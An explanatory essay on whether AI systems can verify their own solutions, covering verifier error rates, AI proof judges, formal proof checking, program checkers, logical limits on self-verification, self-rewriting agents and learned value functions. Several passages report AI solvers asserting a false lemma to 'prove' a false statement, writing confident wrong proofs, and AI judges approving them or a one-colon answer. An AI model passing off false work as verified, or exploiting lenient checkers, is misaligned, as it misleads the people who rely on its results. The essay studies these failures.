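# Can a machine verify its own solutions without a verifier designed by humans?

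## What it means for a machine to verify its own solutions

In self-verification, the AI system that produces a solution also judges whether the solution is correct. Usually, a programmer decides what counts as correct, writes a test for it, and runs the test on the machine's output. Whether a machine can do without the programmer's test has become a practical question because machines now produce work faster than people can read it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its internal models. About half were unverified at the time, according to Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, and within days OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen.

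### Language models and rewards

Much of the evidence comes from language models. Liu defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, which is roughly a word. The model reads the text so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore yield different answers, so engineers sample many and take the most common one (majority voting). They also get models to write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain of thought. In the 2022 experiments that introduced chain of thought, it raised accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems from 16% to 47%, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues recount in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Majority voting typically adds another 10 to 20 points. Neither technique tests an answer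 against anything outside the model's output.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes an action, and its environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. The agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves users on the ground. Hovering over a crowd earns a high reward now, but the mission fails if the battery dies, so a good agent learns to leave and recharge. To do that, it needs a value function, a learned estimate of how much future reward follows from a given situation. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, every training example comes with the right answer, whereas a reinforcement learner has only the results of what it tried. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, using a checker in place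 of the environment. The checker gives a reward of 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails.

### Solvers, verifiers and two kinds of error

A solver produces candidate solutions, and a verifier accepts, rejects or scores them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) represents the solver as a function from a problem $x$ to a solution $y$, and the verifier as a function from the pair $(x, y)$ to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). In self-verification, one model does both. The specification states what counts as a correct solution to $x$. The ground truth is whether $y$ is actually correct, regardless of the verifier's output.

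A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects:

$$\text{FPR} = P(V(x,y)=1 \mid y \text{ wrong}), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(V(x,y)=0 \mid y \text{ correct}).$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives a simple example of a false negative, in which a program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". An audit it cites tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. Checkers also produce false positives, and some language models used as judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

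A sound verifier never accepts a wrong solution. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, so the false negative rate, the share of correct solutions it rejects, also matters. Interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover over several rounds, offer a slightly weaker guarantee. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most $q < 1$, it survives $T$ rounds with probability at most $q^T$; at $q = 1/2$, ten rounds bring that below one in a thousand. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that this guarantee does not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model. A model near the limit of its competence in a subject may miss the flaw in a bad argument or raise spurious objections to a good one.

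In practice, people often trade wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs that human graders had already passed or failed. Acceptances were most reliable when all three models had to pass a proof, and human graders had passed 85.5% of the proofs accepted this way. A majority vote accepted more of the proofs that humans had passed, 91.2% of them. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does, and data about the models can't determine that.

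### Looking right and being right

Verifying a solution means establishing that it meets its specification, while evaluating it means scoring how good it looks. People confuse the two because they usually agree. They differ most clearly when there is a good argument for something false.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI judges on university-level mathematics, includes some problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. Several solvers produced a proof anyway by asserting that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a number system in which every ideal has a single generator. This is false, because no single polynomial generates the ideal of $x$ and $y$ together. Nearly every leading AI judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1.0. On another problem, where half of an "if and only if" claim was false, one solver noticed and said so. One of the judges, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview,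 called the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement" but took off a mark for departing from the task, and also gave 0.9. The high marks for the invented proofs are understandable as evaluations, because the proofs looked like good answers, but as verdicts on correctness those marks are wrong.

Checking an AI system's solutions is hard partly because the system, in Liu's words, "writes just as fluently when it is wrong". Scientific American reported on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians released in early 2026. In the organisers' own trials, language models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. People misjudge such proofs too. OpenAI ran an internal model on the same problems. According to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first believed the model's proof for the second problem was likely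 correct, but concluded that it was not after the official commentary and outside analysis.

A verifier can judge most proofs correctly even when every proof it accepts is wrong. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 attempted proofs of two hard olympiad problems. Each proof contained a critical error. GPT-5 rejected 41 and accepted seven, so anyone who used it to select a correct proof from this set would have selected a wrong one.

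Judges have improved a great deal since then, but the gap has not closed. Liu describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on an older model, then found one. In this system, one AI agent proposes errors and another tests whether each is real. Liu is a co-author of the proof and presents OSVerify as his own group's system, so the comparison is not neutral. Still, the flawed proof looked right to some of the strongest models of late 2026.

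On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Checking it did not require anyone to find it persuasive. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Experts in number theory and in Lean had examined the accepted formal statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some from third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

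### Four things a person may supply

The Riemann case is verification in the full sense, but people wrote both the statement and the checkers. The phrase "without a verifier designed by humans" therefore needs to be made more specific, because people can be involved in at least four places.

Even when the rest of the check is mechanical, a person may supply the specification. Gupta and Joshi point out that the core of Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit they cite of five collections of formal test problems recorded 4,833 findings, including statements so weak that they were empty and statements that nobody could prove. When OpenAI released a Lean-certified proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, critics disputed whether the formal statement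 captured the informal one.

A person may supply the checking procedure, as with Lean's checkers or a script that compares an answer with a key. Language models are harder to classify. Lu and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models a problem and a proposed answer, and asked for some reasoning followed by the word "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers wrote the request, but nobody wrote down the steps of the check. Grayzel's judges also had a reference proof and a marking scheme for each problem.

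A checker can also depend on labels, the examples marked right or wrong from which it learns. The part of OSVerify that tests proposed errors can be trained on solutions with labelled errors. On a set of university competition problems, this training raised the share of wrong solutions that the system rejected from 70.4% to 89.6%, with false negatives held to 5% at most. On a second test set, the share fell slightly, from 84.7% to 83.2%. Even a checking procedure written by a machine can depend on labels. In *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), a language model writes small checking programs, receives examples of their false positives and false negatives, and rewrites them. No human writes the procedure, but a verdict can be identified as a false positive only if the right verdict is already known, and that knowledge comes from outside the rewriting loop.

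The last part of verification is deciding whether to check at all and when to stop. Psychologists would class these decisions as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Rethlas, a proving system that Liu describes, alternates between an agent that writes a proof and an agent that referees it, and it stops when the referee reports zero critical errors and zero gaps. Its designers set that rule in advance, but other models start checking without being set up to do so. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases show that a model writes about checking, but not necessarily that it checks. It is also unclear whether the model or the surrounding program is reflecting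 when the program calls the same model first to answer and then to criticise, a question that Van Duijn and colleagues leave open.

### The weak reading and the strong reading

On the weakest reading, the question is only whether a machine can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using a checking procedure that no person wrote. People may still have stated the task, labelled the training examples and told the machine when to check.

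In the strongest reading, the question is whether a machine can come to tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones when people have supplied none of four things: a standard of correctness, a procedure for checking, labels, or an instruction to check or to stop. Weaker readings remove only some of these. A natural one keeps the standard of correctness and removes the rest.

An even stricter reading could also exclude the learning algorithm, the training text and the hardware, since people made those too, but then no existing machine would qualify and the question would no longer be interesting. Under the strong reading, a machine that is free to set its own specification can choose one that its solution already meets, and then nothing could count as a mistake. Defenders of this reading therefore have to explain where the standard comes from, if not from a person or the machine's convenience,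 and they usually reply that it comes from the world.

Three cases show how much turns on the choice.

The specification for a Sudoku solver is the rules of the puzzle: each row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9 once, and the printed digits stay where they are. A puzzle may have several valid solutions, so Lu and colleagues scored answers against the rules instead of an answer key. If a model reads the rules, writes a correct checking program and runs it on its own grid, it satisfies the weak reading without using any labels. It does not satisfy the strong reading, because a repeated 7 is an error only by human convention. A machine might infer that convention from finished grids, but those grids would then be labels.

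A robot that looks for something to sit on is a different case. Its makers could train it on photographs labelled "chair", but it would then pass over a tree stump and might try to sit on a cardboard chair. Or the robot could lower itself onto things and record whether they hold its weight. After enough attempts it would have a value function that predicts, from the look of an object, how sitting on it will turn out, and every further attempt would test the prediction. No one would have labelled anything or defined a seat. Cases like this favour Richard Sutton's verification principle, which says that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. Even so, somebody chose to reward coming to rest and penalise falling over, and Bista insists that a reward is always a design choice. Whether the robot meets the strong reading depends on whether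 that choice counts as a specification.

With an essay, the specification itself is missing or disputed. A machine can check some requirements, such as a word limit or a required topic, but even then it can go wrong before it starts checking. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) presents a system that turns written instructions into explicit constraints and tests a text against them. Of its 18 false negatives, 12 came from wrong judgements about meaning, and one came from a constraint the system had added to the instruction. To assess the quality of the whole essay, developers fall back on marking schemes and AI judges, but Gupta and Joshi note that the criteria may be wrong as well as the verdicts. A model could write its own marking scheme, apply it and revise the essay until it scored highly. No person would have designed that verifier, so the weak reading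 seems to be met, but there may be no ground truth for the score to match. On the strong reading, the model would also decide what a good essay is, so it could hardly fail its own test.

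## Checking by fixed rules, and what logic forbids

The opposite extreme from a model that marks its own essay is a fixed procedure whose guarantee comes from the mathematics of the problem. People can trust its verdict even if the solver is careless, faulty or dishonest.

### Solutions that are quick to check

Suppose someone claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. A checker could repeat the whole calculation. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, describe a shorter way, which needs two extra integers from the person making the claim. Here they are 1 and −1:

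$$1 \cdot 212 + (-1) \cdot 159 = 53.$$

The checker confirms this sum and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the sum, and so must divide 53. Since 53 is a common divisor, it is the greatest one. The checker would reject a claim that the answer is 51, because 51 does not divide 212. It would also reject 1, which divides both numbers, because every such sum is a multiple of 53 and so cannot equal 1.

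The two integers are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has such a certificate. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there are a checking procedure $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ gives } V(x,w)=1.$$

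$V$ must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The question "does this Sudoku grid have a solution?", asked of grids of any size, is in NP because a completed grid is a certificate. Finding a completed grid may take an enormous search, and most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly by any method.

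The definition guarantees short evidence only when a solution exists. A completed grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but a puzzle with no solution may have no comparably short evidence that it has none. The definition also assumes a procedure that never makes mistakes, so it leaves open whether checking is easier than solving for a language model.

### Testing a matrix product with random vectors

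Some answers are easy to check without a certificate. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product $C$ of matrices $A$ and $B$ in about $3n^2$ steps. The checker picks a random vector $r$ of 0s and 1s, multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares this with $Cr$. If $C = AB$, the two always agree.

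Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the solver returns a matrix $C$ with 51 in place of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
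| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The wrong entry is in the second column, so it affects the comparison only when the second entry of $r$ is 1, which happens half the time. The same reasoning works for larger matrices and any number of errors. If an entry in column $j$ is wrong, we can sort all the vectors into pairs that differ only in position $j$. Within a pair, the difference between $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ changes in the row of the wrong entry, so it cannot be zero for both vectors. At least one vector in each pair therefore reveals the error, so the chance of missing it is at most one half.

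After $k$ rounds with fresh vectors, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most $2^{-k}$. Twenty rounds bring it below one in a million. For matrices with a thousand rows, those rounds take about 60 million steps, while recomputing the product takes a billion multiplications. The false negative rate is zero, and the bound on the false positive rate holds for every wrong matrix, including one chosen to fool the check.

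This guarantee depends on the solver not knowing $r$ in advance. A solver that knew $r$ would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column without being caught. This matters for self-verification, where one system might choose both the answer and the test. One remedy is the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which computes the challenge from the claim itself instead of drawing it at random, so that the solver cannot freely pick a convenient one. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra*, a 2014 paper on checks for other matrix problems, uses this heuristic to remove the live exchange between solver and checker. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that a certain computation is too hard for the solver.

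### Programs that check their own work

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) turned this kind of test into a general theory. Its checker receives an input and a program $P$ that is supposed to compute some function. It can also run $P$ on other inputs of its choice. According to Mori and Itoh's *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, the checker must with high probability output "correct" if $P$ is correct and "incorrect" if $P$ is incorrect. The checker only has to catch errors on the given input, so if $P$ is right there but wrong elsewhere, either output is acceptable.

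A research grant summary on Grantome, a funding database, places program checking between two older methods. Proving a program correct for all inputs is hard, and testing it on examples gives no mathematical guarantee. A checker gives a guarantee about one output at a time.

The best-known example concerns graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If $P$ reports that graphs $G$ and $H$ are isomorphic, the checker runs $P$ repeatedly to work out a relabelling, one point at a time, and then tests it directly.

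If $P$ reports that $G$ and $H$ are not isomorphic, there is no relabelling to test, so the checker tosses a coin to select $G$ or $H$, shuffles the labels of the selected graph, and runs $P$ on $G$ and the shuffled copy. If the original report was right, a correct program will answer "isomorphic" exactly when the coin selected $G$. If the report was wrong, a shuffled $G$ is indistinguishable from a shuffled $H$, and $P$ can give the answer that matches the coin only half the time. After twenty tosses, a false report has less than a one in a million chance of passing.

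The program's own answers to other questions expose its error, without an answer key. This is about as close as classical theory comes to a machine that verifies itself, but people who understood isomorphism designed the coin-tossing procedure.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990). They showed how a program that is usually right can help to repair its own occasional errors. Suppose $P$ should multiply numbers by 7 modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. For the input 20 it should return 39, but a bug makes it return 40. Majority voting on repeated runs is useless, because $P$ returns 40 every time. Self-correction uses the fact that

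$$7x = 7(x+r) - 7r.$$

We can choose $r$ at random, run $P$ on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtract the second result from the first. With $r=50$, the program returns 86 for 70 and 47 for 50, and the difference is 39. Each of the two inputs, considered alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. So if $P$ errs on at most one input in eight, each attempt succeeds with probability at least three quarters, and the most common result of many attempts is almost certainly right.

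All this assumes that $P$ is usually right, which the self-test has to establish. The test runs $P$ on random $x$, $y$ and $x+y$ and checks that $P(x)+P(y)=P(x+y)$. A program that nearly always passes must agree almost everywhere with multiplication by some constant, but the constant may be wrong. For example, a program that multiplies by 8 instead of 7 passes every time. The test therefore also compares $P(x+1)$ with $P(x)+7$, and the 7 has to come from the specification.

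### Models that prove their answers

Fixed checkers can handle much more than arithmetic if they can question the solver. The survey *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes proofs in which a verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate, much as police question suspects separately. This lets a polynomial-time verifier check exponentially long computations. A related result, the PCP theorem, shows how to rewrite a proof in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading a tiny random sample.

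Amit and colleagues applied interactive proofs to machine learning because a model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. If a model scores 90% on algebra tests and answers "42", a user doesn't know whether that answer is one of the 10% it gets wrong. A self-proving model gives its answer and then has to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier meets two conditions: for every question, some honest prover can convince it of the right answer, and no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a wrong answer with probability greater than a small number $s$, the soundness error.

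The model's correctness is guaranteed only on average. Its verifiability is the probability, over questions drawn from a given source, that it produces an answer and convinces the verifier. A model with verifiability $\beta$ answers at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of those questions correctly. If the verifier rejects the proof, the user doesn't learn whether the answer was wrong or only the proof was bad.

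In the experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find greatest common divisors. They used the same verifier as in the example of 212 and 159, which never accepts a wrong answer ($s=0$). Trained on answers alone, the model was right 99.8% of the time but proved none of its answers. After the researchers trained it on examples that included valid proofs, it was right on 98.8% of test questions and proved its answer on 60.3%. Every proved answer was right, so on roughly 38% of the questions the model gave a right answer without proving it.

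Reinforcement learning that rewarded the models when the verifier accepted their proofs raised the share of answers they proved to 78.3%, but the run took more than a month. Training on proofs that spelled out some intermediate steps was far quicker and reached 96.0%. Models trained this way also proved answers to problems that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so they had not merely learned to copy a procedure of fixed length.

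A self-proving model fails even the weak reading of the question, because people write the checking procedure. Hammond and Adam-Day point out this reliance on hand-made verifiers in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also describes the verifier as fixed and manually specified. Amit and colleagues expect a human to prove that the verifier is sound, and their method needs a separately trained model for each kind of problem. The guarantee covers every possible solver, but only for tasks that someone has understood well enough to write a verifier.

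### Three theorems about limits

Could a machine do that work too, and certify its own verifier? Three results in logic seem to stand in the way.

By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks and some programs have it while others lack it. Sorting every list correctly is one such property. Suppose a program, the decider, could always tell whether a program sorts correctly. Take any program $M$ and write a new one that first runs $M$ to the end, discards the result, and then sorts its input by a reliable method. The new program sorts correctly exactly when $M$ eventually stops, so the decider could be used to determine whether $M$ stops. It follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no program can determine this for every $M$.

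Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check proofs in them. If such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem is more general. Write $\Box P$ for "the system can prove $P$". If the system proves

$$\Box P \rightarrow P,$$

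then it already proves $P$. In other words, a system can establish "if I can prove this, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. Gödel's theorem follows when $P$ is a falsehood such as $0=1$. A proof of consistency is a proof that $0=1$ is unprovable, and this implies $\Box(0=1) \rightarrow 0=1$. By Löb's theorem the system would then prove $0=1$, so it would be inconsistent.

### The argument that no machine can verify itself

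From these theorems people sometimes conclude that self-verification is impossible. The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine that verifies its own solutions must establish that its verdicts are correct.
2. The machine is a program, and giving only correct verdicts is a property of its behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide such properties.
3. If the machine relies on formal proofs instead, it must show that its proof system never proves a falsehood. It would then have proved its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's theorem.
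4. If another machine does the checking, the same problem arises for that machine, and so on without end.
5. Therefore no machine can verify itself.

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) presents self-verifiers as a frequently suggested way out of the endless series of verifiers. But it warns that an error in a self-verifier could make it wrongly certify itself, and that Gödel's theorem also limits it.

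The argument starts from a mistaken premise, because a machine can check one solution without proving anything about all the verdicts it will ever give. To check that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, it only has to multiply, subtract and divide. A shopper can likewise add up a bill without first proving that arithmetic is consistent.

Rice's theorem rules out a decider that handles every program, always answers and is always right. It permits one that handles a limited class of programs or sometimes answers "unknown". The theorem matters when the solution is a program that must work on every input. Even then, a solver can restrict itself to programs it can prove correct. Engineers who verify software often use languages in which every program always stops.

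Even without Gödel's theorem, a system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. A proof checker, such as those behind the large computer-checked proofs of 2026, establishes only that a conclusion follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to accept the axioms on other grounds, and the same is true of proofs by human mathematicians.

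The endless series of checkers is a problem for human-designed verifiers too. In practice, the series ends with a checker that people have examined and decided to trust. The theorems allow a machine to check its solutions one by one, but they are an obstacle when it has to prove in advance that whatever its own reasoning will later approve is correct.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

A self-improving machine may have to do exactly that. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical one that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it may assume about its environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to future outcomes. The search produces pairs, each made up of a possible new program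 and a proof. It continues until it proves a statement of this form:

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The machine then switches. The right-hand side includes every better program that the search might find later, so the machine does not automatically adopt the first small improvement it finds. Schmidhuber proved that any switch made this way is the best available choice if the axioms are consistent, which the machine itself cannot prove.

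The new program may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher, so a Gödel machine could end up with a verifier that no human designed. That verifier would still trace back to a human-designed one, because the machine must use its old proof system to prove that the new one is better by the old utility function. The same requirement prevents the machine from adopting a bogus utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing.

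Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, however large. He argues that this is a minor limitation because Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime, and because some improvements are easy to prove. For example, if a change doubles the speed of part of the proof search and takes almost no time to make, the machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating its exact value.

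The problem is harder when the new program will make decisions that the old one cannot foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in its formal system that the action is safe. Before building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule with the same system, it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, because it cannot list the successor's future actions. In this setting, trust means a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains.

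For each action, the guarantee has the form $\Box P \rightarrow P$, where $P$ is the statement that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can already prove $P$. It would therefore have to vet every action of the successor in advance, which would leave little point in building the successor. The agent could avoid this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, by giving the successor a weaker formal system whose reliability the agent's own system can prove. But every later generation would have to do the same, so each would be able to prove less than the one before.

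The obstacle also complicates Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that later rewrites might do damage. He replies that a proof in favour of one rewrite already accounts for all the later rewrites it makes possible. That is true once the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem makes the proof hard to get when the new program will act on further proofs in the same system.

The obstacle is a problem for machines that demand proof, but giving up proof brings back the risk of error. Critics doubt that the obstacle matters much in practice, because people predict their own behaviour tolerably well without proving theorems about themselves, and an AI system could presumably do the same. But this may not be reliable enough for a system that changes itself very often. If it makes a billion changes, each with a one in a million chance of a serious mistake, it will make about a thousand serious mistakes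 on average.

Builders of self-improving software have mostly accepted that risk. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, discusses coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions that score best on programming tests. The researchers found that an agent's score is an unreliable guide to how much its descendants will improve. A Gödel machine would have to settle that question by proof before changing its own code.

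## Checks learned from experience

A machine that can't prove in advance that a judgement is right may still be able to act on it and see what happens. Reinforcement learning works this way. Richard Sutton, who helped found the field and is its best-known advocate, argued in several short essays in November 2001 that AI systems should check their own knowledge like this.

### A procedure and a test of its success

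The verification principle comes from Sutton (2001). *Verification, The Key to AI* argues for it on practical grounds. If a system cannot detect its own errors, people have to find and fix them, and the system can never grow beyond what those people can monitor and understand. Early chess programs followed rules their programmers had written for each kind of position. As the rules accumulated, they interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, and programs that searched through possible moves eventually replaced the rule-based ones. Sutton makes the same complaint about Cyc, a large database of everyday facts that people enter by hand. Such a database may contain the statement that birds have wings, but it has no way to check whether the statement is true.

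Sutton's note of 12 November 2001 explains why a good checker written by an engineer would not satisfy him. He thinks the aim of AI is to hand responsibility for decisions to the system, so how a system was made matters as well as how well it works.

Sutton's essay of 14 November 2001 distinguishes having a procedure from being able to test whether it worked. A robot may know that it can reach the lunchroom by going down one floor. To act on this, it needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and recognising the lunchroom. These routines connect the knowledge to movement and sensation, but to verify the knowledge, the robot also needs a way to determine whether it has arrived. Sutton thought that most robots of the time had the routines but lacked the test. If such a robot classified something as a doorway and then failed to get through it, its later classifications didn't improve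 unless a person stepped in.

Sutton's remedy is the one described earlier, in which a robot looking for a seat tries to sit and measures its success. He admits that this kind of checking is demanding. Even a partial test of a short sentence like "There is a book on the table" involves the sights and touch sensations of picking the book up.

Sutton writes that one need only "attach" suitable tests to the robot's routines, but he does not say who attaches them. If a programmer does, a human has still designed the test. The approach also suits some kinds of knowledge better than others. A robot can test for a doorway by trying to walk through it, but it can hardly use its own movements to test whether Springfield is the capital of Illinois.

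A system may also verify its knowledge at one level but not at another. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, tested each possible move by searching through the positions that could follow, so nobody had to tell it which moves were good. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it used a function that people had tuned to score the positions where the search stopped, and it never checked that function. Sutton points out that the backgammon program TD-Gammon did check its scoring function, and improved it. He adds that planning programs almost never checked a further level, their assumptions about what actions lead to. A programmer can enter the consequences of every chess move, but not whether a colleague will be in her office when someone brings her a bagel.

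### How a later judgement corrects an earlier one

TD-Gammon takes its name from temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton published in 1988. The learner has a value function $V$. It is in a situation $s$, takes an action, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new situation $s'$. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The error is the difference between what the learner now expects and what it expected a moment ago. The learner then moves its old estimate a little way towards the new one:

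$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size.

Suppose a program gives a position the value 0.5, meaning an even chance of winning. One turn later it gives the new position 0.7. The game is not over, so the reward is 0. With a discount of 1, the error is $0 + 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. With a step size of 0.1, the value of the earlier position rises to $0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. The step is small because the improvement may have been luck.

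The program can learn before the game ends. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton explains that capturing a piece raises a chess player's expectation of winning, and this increase immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture.

So far, though, the program has only compared one of its own estimates with another. If it gave every position the value 0.7 and the game never ended, every error would be zero and it would have nothing to correct. Real results prevent this. Suppose a game always goes from position A to position B and then to a win, which brings a reward of 1. Both positions start at 0.5. In the first game, A stays at 0.5 because B has the same value, while B rises to 0.55 because it leads directly to the win. In the second game, A rises to 0.505 because B's value is now higher, and B rises to 0.595. After many games, both approach 1.

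### What TD-Gammon learned

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes applying this method to backgammon. Tesauro's program was a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Given a board position, it estimated each side's chances of a normal win and of a double win. It played both sides and always chose the move with the best estimated result. The last update of each game used the actual result in place of the next estimate. Tesauro also applied part of each correction to earlier positions in the game, with a smaller share for positions further back.

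The network started with random weights, so it played randomly at first, and games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it had learned basic tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, the best network that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used human-designed board features.

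Tesauro then gave those features to the self-taught network, and it became much stronger than any earlier backgammon program. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. So people supplied some of the concepts that the best versions used to describe a position, but the network learned for itself which positions were good.

The program also corrected a mistake in expert play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a single piece to an exposed point, risking a hit in the hope of a strong position. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured moving one of the rearmost pieces instead. In a rollout, the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the results. A few top players tried the new move and did well in tournaments, and the old one virtually disappeared from competition.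 Rollouts alone would have been weaker evidence, because the program plays both sides and its own faults may affect the result. A network trained to reproduce the experts' judgements would have learned to prefer the old move.

TD-Gammon's estimates of a position's value were often off by a tenth of a point or more, which is frequently larger than the difference between a good move and a better one. Tesauro explains that the network still ranks moves correctly because the positions a player can reach with one roll are similar, so its estimates for them are all off by about the same amount. A learned verifier can therefore be good at choosing between candidates even if its estimate of each one's quality is inaccurate.

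### How AlphaZero reconsiders a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined a learned scoring function with a search like the one that made Deep Blue strong. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules. For each position, its network produces a probability $p(a)$ for every legal move $a$, which serves as a first proposal, and a value $v$, which predicts the result of the game.

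Before it plays, AlphaZero tests the proposal. It runs through possible continuations hundreds of times, and at each position on the way it picks the move with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value the search has found after move $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of times it has tried that move, $N$ is the number of times it has tried all the moves from the position, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favours moves that the network proposed, but it shrinks each time the search tries them, so the choice then depends more on $Q(a)$. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses this value to update the averages of all the moves on the path. If the game ends on the path, the search uses the actual result instead.

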